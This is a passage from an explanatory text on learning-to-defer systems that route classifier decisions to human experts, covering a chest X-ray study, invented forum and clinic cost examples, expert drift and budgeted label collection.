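Both results assume accurate probabilities and perfect reviewers. On a real system that matches records describing the same entity, Muric and Minton report an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of pairs going to review. They had no true labels for these pairs and calculated F1 from the classifier's own probabilities, so the true F1 is lower if the classifier is overconfident.

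### Deferral with a fixed medical model

Sun and colleagues also used a fixed classifier and trained only the deferrer, so none of these three applied studies tests α₁ and α₂. Their main dataset contains radiologists' judgments of 324 chest X-rays, made with and without AI assistance. For each of 14 possible findings, the deferrer chooses among the AI, a radiologist, and a radiologist who sees the AI's output.

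| Who answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist | 91.9% |
| AI | 92.0% |
| Radiologist with AI output | 92.3% |
| Best deferral between AI and unaided radiologist | 92.0% |
| Best deferral among all three | 97.5% |

The best three-way system deferred 38.2% of cases. A deferrer given only the name of the finding did equally well, so most of the gain seems to come from learning which option is best for each finding. It is odd, then, that choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist gave no gain. Sun and colleagues suspect that overfitting was the cause.

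The small number of cases also affected the design. The combination of radiologists varied from image to image, so there was very little data to train a deferrer for each person. Sun and colleagues instead pooled the radiologists' judgments into one expert, whose accuracy may differ from that of any single doctor. With so few cases, the simpler loss also worked better. A simple network that estimated whether each choice would be correct beat one trained with a consistent deferral loss, which reached at most 94.4%.

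### A forum and a clinic

The same questions lead to quite different choices in these two invented cases:

| Question | Forum with 40 reviewers | Clinic with one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier ever work alone? | No, someone is always on shift | Yes, every night |
| How capable is it? | Small text model | Large licensed image model, which the clinic can't retrain |
| How many expert decisions are on record? | 2,000, or 50 per reviewer | 2,000, all from the specialist |
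| What do errors cost? | About the same for either label | A miss costs 50 reviews, a false alarm 5 |
| How many cases can people take? | 200 of 1,000 posts a day | 30 of 100 scans a day |

The forum should try joint training, because its model is small and its reviewers are always available. It should include settings with α₂ greater than α₁, because equal weights reproduced the staged classifier in the swear-word example. It can group reviewers by the sections or dialects they know best, and compare settings with reviewers making 20% of the decisions.

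The clinic has no classifier loss weights to choose. If its specialist is nearly always right, a scan that the AI labels clear is worth reviewing when the chance of disease is above 2%, and a scan it labels diseased is worth reviewing when the chance of a false alarm is above 20%. If 45 scans a day qualify, the clinic should send the 30 with the largest expected saving. Yu and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal when the number of reviews is limited. A "clear" scan with a 4% chance of disease saves $0.04\times50-1=1$ review, while a "diseased" scan with a 30% chance of being a false alarm saves $0.3\times5-1=0.5$. The "clear" scan should therefore go to the specialist first, even though the AI is much more confident about that scan.

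At night, the AI should label a scan diseased whenever the chance of disease is above 5/55, or about 9%, because a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Sun and colleagues suggest showing the AI's output to a doctor from a different specialty as another option for out-of-hours care. The clinic would need recorded decisions from such doctors to know when this helps.

### When experts change

Any of these choices can go out of date when experts tire, improve or leave. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that a change in an expert's accuracy affects the best decision only if it crosses the classifier's accuracy. If reviewers' accuracy falls from 98% to 92% on posts where the classifier is right 80% of the time, the posts should still go to the reviewers.

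They trained the classifier and deferrer jointly, using Mozannar and Sontag's loss with ρ = 1, and let the "defer" output change over time. One version has a separate "defer" output for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from earlier steps and receives feedback on whether the expert's last observed answer was right. The label task stays the same throughout.

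For CIFAR-10, Mou and colleagues simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three real annotators. One annotator's accuracy fell sharply late in the session, another's dropped temporarily, and the third's declined more gradually. The table gives system accuracy in percent.

| System | Late collapse | Temporary lapse | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
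| Separate output for each position | 93.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 |
| Recurrent network | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Recurrent network, no feedback | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Most of the gain came from learning each annotator's usual pattern, since withholding feedback reduced the gain by at most 0.4 points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' real answers, although the smallest was within the noise. But the accuracy curves came from those same answers, so the replay doesn't show that an annotator would follow the same pattern on another day.

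A learned pattern can go out of date. When Mou and colleagues took the annotator whose accuracy gradually declines and lowered that accuracy by a further 15 points for five images, the recurrent network's advantage on those images fell from 0.9 points to 0.15. When they extended the session by ten images and made this annotator 10 points less accurate than at the end of training, the network did 1.6 points worse than ordinary joint training.

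Strong drift within a session also seems uncommon. Of 2,571 annotators, only 18 lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves, and half of those had failed the attention checks. For a test on chest X-rays, the researchers took a weekly pattern from a study of radiology reports and scaled it to radiologists' measured accuracy. The drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it. Staff turnover is probably a bigger concern for most forums than tiredness over an afternoon.

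Feedback arrives only on deferred cases, so a system that stops deferring to someone can't detect when that person improves. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* explores by choosing at random, with a small probability, among all labels and available experts. It also leaves absent experts out of the loss. A forum could instead send a few extra posts to a reviewer returning from leave, which would avoid putting random labels on real posts. Forty answers would usually be enough to detect a rise in the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 90%.

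Keswani and colleagues say the system may need retraining when a new reviewer has different strengths from the old ones. They suggest avoiding this by training with experts who each cover a distinct part of the input space, then assigning each newcomer to the matching part. This fits the forum's reviewer groups well, but if a whole group leaves, the forum has to repeat the selection procedure.

The cases can also change. When Yu and colleagues applied their river classifier to ten other stations, its error rate ranged from 34% to 83%. A check for unfamiliar data flagged the data from every day at all ten stations and sent it to review. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight stations, but only if reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

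### Saving on expert decisions

Repeating the procedure requires new expert decisions. Keswani and colleagues paid each crowdworker $4 to judge 50 posts, or 8 cents a post. At that rate, their moderation dataset cost roughly $1,200. Having every worker judge every post would have cost about $20,000, and specialists cost much more than crowdworkers.

DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, reduce this cost by asking at most one expert about each training case. They assume that the true labels are already known, and keep a set of candidate deferral rules. For each case, the algorithm does the following:

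1. It picks one expert at random.
2. It asks that expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement among the candidate rules over the expert's term in the loss.
3. It weights the answer by one over the probability of obtaining it, so that the average loss stays correct.
4. It drops candidates whose loss is clearly worse than the best one's.

With four experts and a disagreement of 0.5 among the candidates, the algorithm has a 1/8 chance of obtaining a particular expert's answer, so it gives that answer a weight of 8. Once the remaining candidates agree about an expert on some kind of case, the algorithm stops requesting that expert's answers for those cases.

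On ten public datasets, the method reached about the same system accuracy as asking every expert about every case. It needed roughly 35–40% of the answers on tasks with two experts, and less than 30% on tasks with more. Much of this saving comes from asking only one expert per case, which halves the number of answers when there are two experts. DeSalvo and colleagues didn't compare their method with asking one random expert per case, so the benefit of the disagreement rule is unclear.

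The experts were also simulated. Each was always right on one label and guessed on the others, which makes their strengths unusually easy to learn. All the experiments used staged training. The paper includes a version for joint training with similar guarantees but does not test it.

The held-out cases need a more complete set of reviewer answers than the training cases do. Different values of α₂ may send the same post to different reviewers, and the forum can score each choice directly only if it has that reviewer's answer. Collecting answers from all 40 reviewers on 500 held-out posts takes 20,000 answers, which cost $1,600 at 8 cents each. If the reviewers are divided into four groups and each group gives one answer per post, the forum needs 2,000 answers, which cost $160.
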